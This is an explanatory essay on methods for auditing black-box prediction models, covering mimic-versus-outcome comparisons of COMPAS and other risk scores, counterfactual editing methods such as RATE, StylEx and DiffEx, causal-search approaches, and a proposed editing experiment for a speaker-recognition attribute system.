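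Calibration fits the scores to the outcomes, so it hides any error that affects everyone equally. If a lender's score overstated every borrower's risk by half, the calibrated score would look correct.

Two curves can also differ by chance. To measure this, Tan and colleagues split the data many times, trained both models on each part, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference at each value of a descriptor:

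difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2·Cov)

The variances measure how much each curve moves from one split to the next, and the covariance measures how much the two curves move together. Because both models are trained on the same people, the formula can subtract sampling noise that shifts both curves the same way. Each interval applies to a single value, such as age 50, so someone who checks 60 ages for a gap should expect a few false ones, although Tan and colleagues describe their variance estimate as conservative.

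### Scores with known ingredients

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose inputs were public. One was a simple score for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They calculated this score for 126,457 stops made in 2012 and trained a mimic on 40 variables. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other variables a weight of zero.

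The Chicago score estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 variables and said the score used eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused eight, so they carried information about shootings that the police had left out of the score.

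Race probably varies with some of the eight inputs, but the mimic gave it no weight because those inputs already accounted for the score. A mimic that has every input can separate the variables a score uses from those merely associated with it. The New York test was easy because the score was an exact sum of three columns in the table. The Chicago test was harder because Tan and colleagues did not know the formula. But neither test covered the case where an input is missing.

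### What the comparison found in COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial score sold by Northpointe (now equivant), estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. Tan and colleagues trained their two models on these data.

| Descriptor | COMPAS mimic compared with outcome model |
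|---|---|
| Number of earlier offences | much the same |
| Age 20 to 70 | much the same |
| Age 18 and 19 | mimic shows low risk; outcomes show the highest |
| Over 70 | the two differ |
| Race | mimic gives more risk to African Americans and less to white defendants than the outcomes do |
| Gender | mimic gives more risk to women and less to men than the outcomes do |

The age differences are based on few people. Of the fewer than 7,000 defendants in the data set, about 35 (0.5%) were over 70 and about 200 were between 18 and 20. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may be too simple to represent combinations of variables. Among very young defendants, risk depended strongly on gender, the charge and the length of stay. A score that cannot combine these with age might compensate by lowering the predicted risk for everyone of that age.

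ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives more direct evidence of the gender difference. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The same label therefore meant a lower risk for women, and we can conclude this without a mimic or knowledge of the inputs.

The mimic does not reproduce COMPAS very well, and everything else in the table depends on this match. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If scores are spread evenly over that scale, they have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the mimic accounts for only about half of their variation. A linear model had an error of 2.1 and a random forest 2.0, so a more flexible model did not help. Training the mimic on an extra 3,000 defendants who had scores but no known outcomes only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues concluded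 that the data probably lacked some of COMPAS's inputs.

### A test for missing descriptors

They also proposed a direct test for missing inputs. Suppose a score S and an outcome O both depend on the recorded descriptors x and on something unrecorded, z, such as whether the person has a job:

S = f(x) + a·z + noise

O = g(x) + b·z + other noise

To keep the algebra simple, let z be unrelated to x and the two kinds of noise unrelated to each other. The best mimic then learns f(x), and its error is a·z plus noise. The outcome model learns g(x), and its error is b·z plus noise. The covariance of the two errors is

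a·b·Var(z)

If having no job raises both the score and the real risk, a and b have the same sign. The mimic and the outcome model will then both predict too low for people without jobs, and their errors will be positively correlated. This correlation is C in the lens model equation.

| Score | 95% interval for the correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club, a loan company | 0.00 to 0.03 |
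| New York stops | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The missing input, z, can be important even if the correlation between the two models' errors is only 0.11. If z is the only thing the errors share, their correlation is z's correlation with the mimic's errors multiplied by its correlation with the outcome model's errors. If z accounts for 25% of the variation in the mimic's errors and 5% of the variation in the outcome model's, the result is √0.25 × √0.05, or about 0.11. Arrests are hard to predict from anything, so z's correlation with the outcome model's errors will usually be small.

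If z does not predict the outcome, b is zero and so is the covariance, however large a is. Suppose a lender adds points to the score of everyone born in an odd-numbered month. The mimic will score about half of the borrowers too low and the other half too high, but birth month is unrelated to repayment, so these errors will be unrelated to those of the outcome model. An auditor would especially want to find an input like this, because it changes people's scores without helping to predict repayment.

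Tan and colleagues conclude from the near-zero correlation that the Lending Club data are not missing any key input. But their mimic's typical error was 2.6 points on a scale from 2 to 36, and even a random forest was off by 2.5. Lending Club may use inputs that are missing from the data and irrelevant to default, or it may combine the recorded inputs in a way that neither model captured. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and a mimic's low fidelity is a reason for caution whatever the correlation.

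The test can also suggest missing inputs when there are none. If the additive form prevents both models from learning the same combination of descriptors, their errors will be correlated. Tan and colleagues also define the errors by their size, and medium-risk people may have larger errors in both models because their outcomes are the least certain and their scores can vary in both directions. For COMPAS, the failure of the random forest makes it less likely that both models missed the same combination, and other evidence also points to missing inputs.

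### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica had already compared COMPAS scores with outcomes in 2016. Its reporters fitted a regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who received a medium or high score rather than a low one. They held constant age, gender, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Because it controls for reoffending, the regression compares defendants with the same true outcome.

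The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That percentage applies to defendants with every other variable at its baseline, who are men aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. For them, the regression gives a probability of 17.9% for a white defendant and 25.9% for a Black one. If a white defendant's probability is 50%, the same coefficient gives an otherwise identical Black defendant a probability of 62%, which is 23% more.

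ProPublica also compared error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

Both analyses use the true class, but a risk score differs from a cow detector because people with the same outcome may have had different risks beforehand, whereas a photograph shows either a cow or a camel. In an invented example, a score depends only on a person's criminal record. People with long records get a high score, and 60% of them reoffend, compared with 30% of the others. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 600 people in A and 400 in B have long records.

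| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 520 | 580 |
| … of whom had a high score | 240 (46%) | 160 (28%) |
| Reoffended | 480 | 420 |
| … of whom had a low score | 120 (25%) | 180 (43%) |

The pattern is close to the one ProPublica found, although the score ignores group membership and treats everyone with the same record alike. Unequal error rates may still be a good reason to object to a score, because innocent people in group A are misjudged more often. But they do not show that the score uses group membership or any proxy for it other than the record. ProPublica's regression is stronger evidence of that because it also controls for the record, though its strength depends on how well it does so.

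### The dispute over age and missing inputs

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) objected that ProPublica's regression mishandles age. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. If the regression adjusts for age incorrectly, part of the effect of age will appear as an effect of race.

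To find out how COMPAS depends on age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score that anyone of each age had received. People with no criminal history and a first arrest at their current age should have nothing to raise their score, so their scores should reflect age alone. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight, which implies that these lowest scores lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found instead that the lowest score on COMPAS's raw scale falls by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 per year up to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

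ProPublica's published regression table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), not the straight-line effect of age that Rudin and colleagues describe. Their objection still applies because the median ages of Black and white defendants, 27 and 33, fall in the same band, so the regression treats a typical defendant from each group as equally old. On Rudin and colleagues' own curve, that age difference alone corresponds to about 0.34 points on the raw scale.

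They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The best model's typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Because the improvement was small, they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

However, average error can improve only slightly even when the racial gap is sizeable. If half of the defendants are Black and race shifts the remainder by a fixed amount, a fall in average error from 0.520 to 0.506 corresponds to a shift of about 0.24 points, as much as being four years younger on the same age curve. The estimate is rough, and missing inputs could account for all of the shift, but the result does not show that the racial gap is negligible.

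Missing inputs are the more serious problem, and Rudin and colleagues criticize both Distill-and-Compare and ProPublica for this. For the general COMPAS score, their data included all four questionnaire items about criminal involvement, but none of the 12 about work and education and none of the 10 about drug use. When a recorded descriptor is correlated with a missing one, a mimic trained on such data attributes some of the missing descriptor's effect to the recorded one.

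The algebra of the missing-descriptor test also shows how this affects a paired comparison. Suppose the unrecorded z rises by c for each unit of a recorded descriptor x. The mimic's slope for x is then too large by a·c and the outcome model's by b·c, so the difference between them is off by

(a − b)·c

Comparing the two models removes the error only if the score gives z exactly the weight the outcomes justify. If COMPAS overweights unemployment, and unemployment is more common among Black defendants, the paired models will show a racial difference even if the score never uses race. The difference would be real and worth knowing about, but the auditor would wrongly attribute it to race.

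Outsiders cannot easily check what is missing. Rudin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS uses 137 variables. equivant called that number false in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another critical article, and said the risk assessment has six inputs. In a later exchange, Rudin, Wang and Coker put the number for the violent crime score at up to 26 in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The figures may count different things, since COMPAS first combines questionnaire items into a few scales.

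In that exchange, the company called its published formula "clearly informal" and said that the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they had been right about age. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relation between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that the score depended only weakly on criminal history was therefore at least partly due to measuring that descriptor incorrectly.

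Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the outcome data also included too many reoffenders. ProPublica had dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, because it could not follow them for two years, but had kept those who had reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing them hardly changed the error rates for Black and white defendants. In an outcome model, extra reoffenders mainly raise the constant. If they resemble the other reoffenders, the curves for age or race keep their shape in log-odds, which is also why case-control studies can oversample patients.

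ProPublica's regression and the paired models show that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the recorded variables. Rudin and colleagues show that the difference may be due to age and to answers that nobody outside the company has. None of the three analyses can settle whether COMPAS depends on race or on stand-ins for it, though someone with access to the formula could check directly.

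### Two studies from 2026

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They also made 24 copies, each with a planted flaw, such as a reversed risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra could not see inside the models, but it could run each one on any imaginary patient, which the COMPAS auditors could not do. For each model, it wrote a surrogate and listed the model's problems and any surprising relationships.

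On average, the surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and a program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. The surrogates therefore described the models very well, but with a median of 128 terms, they were not easy to read.

Liu and Yang then compared the models with the outcomes. They took 601 surprising relationships from the eight unflawed models and tested each one on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables. Some of the others may be real but too weak to detect, because a relationship counted as holding only if its 95% interval excluded zero. All 17 established relationships they tested held.

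Their results also show a weakness in paired models. Of the 601 relationships, 103 agreed with outcomes in the patients used to train the models, but only 34 of those 103 held in later patients. A flexible black box can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and an outcome model fitted to the same data can learn them too. The two curves will then match even though the pattern doesn't hold for other people. Tan and colleagues believed that their Lending Club data resembled the data the company had used, so agreement there is weaker evidence than it would be with new borrowers. An auditor should fit the outcome model to people whose data wasn't used to train the black box, and preferably to later ones.

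*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the lens model to language models judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers based on word patterns separated the two kinds of text well, so the texts contained valid cues. The language models' answers did not separate them, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot produce this reversal, because it would shift the answers for both kinds of text equally.

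Laubrock could also examine the language models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on that activity also separated the texts well, so the models had encoded the relevant information but either failed to use it or used it in the wrong direction. An auditor with only the outputs and outcomes could see that the answers did not follow the valid cues, but could not tell whether the model had failed to detect those cues or had detected and misused them.

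## Changing a descriptor to see whether the attribute changes

An investigator who can run the model again can perform an *intervention*, which means changing one property of an input and comparing the two outputs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser describe two examples in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020). In the first, researchers compared pictures of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancer. In the second, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", and the label became "monocular" after somebody crudely recoloured the hand light beige.

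Comparing highlighted lesions with other patients' lesions would have been weaker evidence, because doctors may highlight the more suspicious ones. When both pictures show the same lesion, neither the patient nor the lesion can explain the difference. Nothing outside the picture can either, because the network receives only the picture. The remaining risk is that the edit also changed something else, as the crude recolouring may have done.

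### The average effect

A single input may be unusual, so investigators repeat the edit on many. The *average effect* of a descriptor is the mean difference in the output when they set the descriptor to two values, a and b, in the same inputs:

average effect = mean of (output at b − output at a)

In an invented example, an attribute is present when a recording contains breath or echo, unless the line is very noisy. An investigator makes a modal and a breathy version of each of four recordings.

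| Recording | Modal version | Breathy version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a studio | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Man in a studio | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Man in an echoing hall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman on a very noisy line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is 2/4, so breathiness raises the share of recordings with the attribute by 50 percentage points. If all four people had spoken in echoing halls, the effect would have been zero with the same network. An average effect therefore depends on the collection as well as the model.

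Opposite effects can also cancel. If an attribute is present in women with low voices and men with high ones, raising the pitch removes it for some women and adds it for some men. The average change may be zero even though the output depends on pitch, so investigators should also report how many outputs changed in each direction.

### A difference without an effect

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a reward model score all the reviews. The errors lowered the scores, so reviews beginning with a vowel scored worse than the others, although the first letter itself should make no difference.

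They then had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with the other kind of letter and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. So they had it rewrite the new version back again, which gave them two versions without errors. These are the scores for two of their examples:

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel, with errors | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
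| Consonant, no errors | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

The apparent effect of beginning with a vowel depends on which versions we compare.

- *The two originals*: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- *Each original with its first rewrite*: the differences are −2.0 and 0, with an average of −1.0.
- *The two rewrites of each review*: the differences are 0 and −0.1, with an average of −0.05.

In the full experiment, the first two estimates moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the third stayed close to zero. For reward models in actual use, comparing groups of answers gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did, and smaller ones for sentiment. The developers of one reward model had tried to correct several biases, including a preference for long answers, but the improvement on length was smaller when measured by rewriting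 than it had appeared.

### StylEx: finding the property by editing

An instruction to rewrite must name the property, and nobody has a name for BA9. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method for image classifiers that doesn't need a name at the start. It uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Some of the generator's internal numbers each control a single visible property.

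1. *Train the generator with the classifier.* An encoder converts each photograph into numbers, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from these numbers and the classifier's output. Training penalises the generator if the result looks unreal, differs from the original or gets a different output from the classifier.
2. *Search the controls.* To explain the class "dog", the software takes images that the classifier does not call dogs. It moves each control up and down and keeps the one that raises the "dog" score most on average. It then sets aside the images on which this control had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.
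3. *Name the change.* People watch animations of photographs as a control moves and describe the change in one to four words. For the top control of an age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses".

The search measures the average effect of each control before anyone knows what the control does. Lang and colleagues also tested, on 1,000 images, how often changing up to ten controls reversed the classifier's decision.

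| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Training the generator jointly with the classifier hardly mattered for faces but was essential for retinas, where the disease shows in fine details. Without the classifier, the generator produced only healthy retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reversing 94% of the classifier's decisions required changing 40 controls.

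Joint training could also lead the generator to satisfy the classifier by adding faint patterns that people don't notice. Viewers would then name the visible glasses, although the patterns had caused part of the change in score. An investigator could check for this by adding glasses with separate editing software.

Lang and Mosseri (2022) emphasise in *Introducing StylEx* that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". Yet they also suggest using the animations to conclude that dogs are more likely than cats to have their mouths open. The animations show only that opening the mouth raises this classifier's "dog" score.

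### Explaining in Diffusion: naming the property first

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, and people must name each control. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024; published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025) introduces DiffEx, a method that avoids both requirements. A model that handles both images and text lists properties from a few sample pictures, ordered from general to specific, such as beak, beak colour and yellow. Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, then edits pictures to show each property, and the classifier scores them before and after the edit. DiffEx keeps the most influential categories, then tests their subtypes and keeps only those with more influence than their category.

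Because the generator can draw entire scenes, Kazimi and colleagues could also explain classifiers of food, clothing and places. Adding a tractor made a place seem more rural, and adding a collar made an animal much more likely to be classified as a dog. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both made the person seem much younger, an effect that testing one descriptor at a time would have missed.

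The two versions of the paper define influence differently. The 2024 version averages the absolute changes in score. In the conference version, Kazimi and colleagues take the absolute value of the average change. If glasses raise the score by 0.3 in one photograph and lower it by 0.3 in another, the influence is 0.3 by the 2024 definition and zero by the conference definition. The conference definition therefore misses opposite effects that cancel out, but the 2024 definition counts every random disturbance from the editing software as influence.

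In one user study, 35 people looked at edited pictures of birds and chose which of four properties best explained each edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions of a picture. But with DiffEx they also saw the property's name, so the comparison does not show that DiffEx's edits are clearer.

In the other study, 50 people rated edits from 1 to 5. The average rating for showing the intended property was 3.7 for faces and 3.4 for birds, and the average for leaving everything else unchanged was 3.2 for both. A rating of 3.2 is barely above the middle of the scale, though Kazimi and colleagues conclude that their edits minimise unrelated changes. They acknowledge that unintended changes could affect the classifier's scores, which matters especially for medical images.

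The DiffEx paper also reports ten influential properties per classifier, compared with three to eight for StylEx. But the StylEx figure counts only the properties mentioned in its paper, and one of DiffEx's ten for the leaf-disease classifier is "disease presence", which doesn't explain how the classifier detects disease. DiffEx improves on StylEx more clearly in that it needs no new generator, covers more kinds of picture and names each edit. But it can find only properties on its list, so StylEx is the better method to follow for investigating BA9.

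### Side effects, unnatural inputs and linked descriptors

Speeding up a recording of a man's voice until his pitch rises from 120 to 200 hertz raises every other frequency by the same factor. A vocal-tract resonance at 500 hertz rises to 833 hertz. If the attribute changes, either the pitch or the resonances could be the cause. The investigator can detect such side effects by measuring all the descriptors again after the edit. If she can't prevent one, she can make another version with only the side effect, in this case higher resonances with the original pitch. If the attribute changes as often in that version as in the sped-up one, the sped-up version provides no evidence that the attribute depends on pitch.

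Measuring the edited recording again reveals only changes that the descriptors cover. The software might add a faint buzz that none of BA-LR's 88 measures picks up. The investigator can therefore make a *sham edit* by processing the original recording with the same software but leaving the pitch unchanged. She then compares the higher-pitched version with the sham version, since both should contain any such buzz.

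Rewriting text twice works on the same principle. Reber and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the property. The second assumption fails for a yes/no attribute. If the buzz alone switches the attribute on, the attribute will be present in both versions, which hides any effect of pitch that would also have switched it on. Using the network's number before it is converted to yes or no is better, although the two effects may not add there either.

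An edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. If an attribute changes when an investigator raises the pitch of a man's voice to 400 hertz, the network may be reacting to the unnatural sound rather than to the pitch itself.

- Keep each edit within the range of real recordings that are similar in other respects.
- Change the descriptor in small steps, and check whether the output jumps only when the recording stops sounding natural.
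- Train a separate classifier to distinguish edited recordings from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the software is leaving traces.
- Count how many of the 205 attributes change after a sham edit. If 40 do, the software is disturbing the network too much.

Edits inside a model also need a baseline, because Korznikov and colleagues found that editing a language model with partly random autoencoders could work almost as well as editing it with trained ones.

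Some descriptors cannot change alone. Average and median pitch, for example, are so closely related that it makes sense to change them together. One property may also influence another, as when a person's gender affects the work history on their CV. The *direct effect* of gender on a CV-screening model is the change in output when the auditor changes only the gender. The *total effect* also includes the change in output caused by any resulting changes in work history. To check whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, an auditor needs the direct effect.

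### Testing explanations against measured effects

Once researchers have measured effects by editing, they can check whether other explanation methods predict them correctly. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) made this possible for restaurant reviews with *CEBaB*. They paid people to edit 2,299 reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled all four aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal.

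Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict the overall rating. The table shows how much the ratings rose when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | BERT's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 stars | +1.84 stars |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

They describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The effects rank in the same order, but service affected BERT's ratings 45% more than people's, and ambiance 37% more. This comparison is stronger than the one using paired models for COMPAS, because both columns measure the effects of the same edits.

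They then tested methods that estimate these effects without the edited reviews. One method simply compares two groups, subtracting BERT's average output for reviews that describe the food as bad from its average for reviews that describe it as good. A simple form of matching did better. For each review, it finds another real review with the desired label for food and the same labels for everything else, then subtracts one output from the other.

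No method beat matching overall, and only two other methods reached the best score on any measure. One was a surrogate model that predicts BERT's output from the four aspect labels. This is encouraging for surrogates, but the four aspects cover much of what determines a restaurant rating, while the 88 acoustic measures may cover much less of what determines BA9.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a successor with longer texts and more concepts. It contains interviews with nurses, patients' descriptions of symptoms and personal statements for job applications. GPT-4o writes each text from a set of concept values, an invented persona and a template. They measure a concept's total effect by changing it, recalculating the concepts that depend on it and having GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

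The study tested eight explanation methods on five models. The table gives average results for the main approaches. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on the output.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 69% |
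| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49–0.51 | 64–65% |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erasing a concept inside the model (symptom texts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

By that measure, the language model's edits were no better than guessing the order, which would be right about half the time. In earlier work on CEBaB, such edits had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that the results differ because humans wrote the CEBaB edits and language models are good at imitating human editors, whereas LIBERTy tests whether an edit follows its causal model.

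LIBERTy's design may also favour matching, because the matched texts come from the same GPT-4o process as the reference texts. When GPT-4o writes a text again, it may also change wording unrelated to the concept, and those changes would count towards the measured effect. An investigator should therefore test an editing method on her own kind of data before relying on it.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive to race, gender and age than models trained on the data, probably because its developers trained it to avoid bias. This fits the results for job applications, where GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.42, compared with a true effect of 0.64. But when predicting violence against nurses, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and above the true effect of 0.48.

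### When nobody can edit the input

An auditor may have only a table of past outputs and descriptors, or inputs such as X-rays that are hard to edit realistically. Sani and colleagues propose searching such a table for patterns that distinguish possible causes of the output from variables that are only correlated with it. They assume that the output cannot affect the contents of the image.

The search method, called FCI, begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent among cases that have the same values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of these independences to interpret the remaining links.

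| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| descriptor → output | the descriptor affects the output |
| descriptor ↔ output | a hidden variable affects both, and the descriptor does not affect the output |
| descriptor o→ output | the descriptor affects the output, a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |
| no link | the two are independent once certain other variables are fixed |

Sani and colleagues used 5,000 artificial images of shapes to show how this can reveal a hidden variable. The correct answer for each image depended on whether it contained a vertical bar or a circle. Horizontal bars and circles both made a rectangle more likely, and images with a horizontal bar were less likely to have a vertical one. A network trained on the images was right 81% of the time. They then left the circle out of the table of descriptors.

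1. Among images that are alike in having or lacking a vertical bar, a horizontal bar gives no information about the output. The search removes the link between them.
2. If the images are also alike in containing a rectangle, the horizontal bar becomes informative again. A rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to be due to a circle, and circles raise the output.
3. This pattern means that the rectangle does not affect the output. Since the output cannot affect the rectangle either, something hidden must affect both. The search therefore draws rectangle ↔ output.

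The circle is the hidden variable. The search marked the vertical bar only as a possible cause, although the network had learned from answers that depended on the bar. With fewer descriptors, the search would have found even less. In the headset example, if the table contained only pitch and the attribute, the search would mark pitch as a possible cause because it would have no third variable to reveal the pattern.

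Sani and colleagues also applied the method to bird photographs and chest X-rays, repeating the search on random resamples of the data. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups, the most stable causes or possible causes were wing shape and wing pattern. For a network that detected pneumonia, the most stable were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and cloudy areas in the lung.

The X-ray result is weak evidence about how the network recognises pneumonia. The comparison group contained only X-rays whose reports mentioned no findings, so any image with one of the three findings came from the pneumonia group. A network that recognised pneumonia from something else could therefore still produce outputs that varied with all three. The stability measure also counts → and o→ links together, so a highly stable result may mean only that the search repeatedly failed to rule out a descriptor.

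Applying the search to BA-LR would require a shorter list of descriptors. The method does not allow variables that determine one another, and near-duplicates such as average and median pitch almost do. Too many descriptors also leave few recordings with the same combination of values. For the birds, Sani and colleagues reduced 312 descriptors to 26. They recommend checking the results by editing inputs once realistic edits become possible.

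### The experiment BA-LR still needs

Software can already change the pitch of a voice recording or add breath noise, and a public library from Inria, based on Ben-Amor's doctoral work but with improved models, extracts binary attributes from audio files. Yet nobody appears to have published a study that alters recordings and then extracts the attributes again. *Opening the black box in speaker recognition*, a 2024 study of French voices by Millot and colleagues, suggests that several attributes group speakers by phonation type. This experiment could test that claim.

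1. Take one extract from each of 100 speakers who were not in the training data, half of them women.
2. Make four versions of each extract: a sham edit, one with a different pitch, one with added breath and one with added echo.
3. Measure the 88 descriptors again. Reject any version in which other descriptors changed by more than they normally vary between extracts from the same speaker.
4. Extract the attributes from every version and compare each edited version with the sham.

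BA144 is mostly active in men with low voices. Raising the men's pitch should switch it off in some of them if it depends on pitch, but leave it on if it depends on the resonances of a long vocal tract. After listening to the recordings, Millot and colleagues suspected that BA51 responds to both breath and echo. If so, adding either one should switch it on in some recordings.

Suppose that raising the pitch of 100 recordings switches an attribute on in 18 and off in 4. The average effect is (18 − 4)/100, or 0.14. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.004. Among 205 attributes with the same number of switches, about one would be this lopsided by chance, so the investigator should choose the attribute and the expected direction in advance or correct for all 205.

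For BA9, she could begin by changing the descriptors that rank highest in its mapping. If none of these changes affects BA9, she could train a voice generator together with BA-LR, as StylEx does for images, and search for a change in the sound that switches BA9 on.
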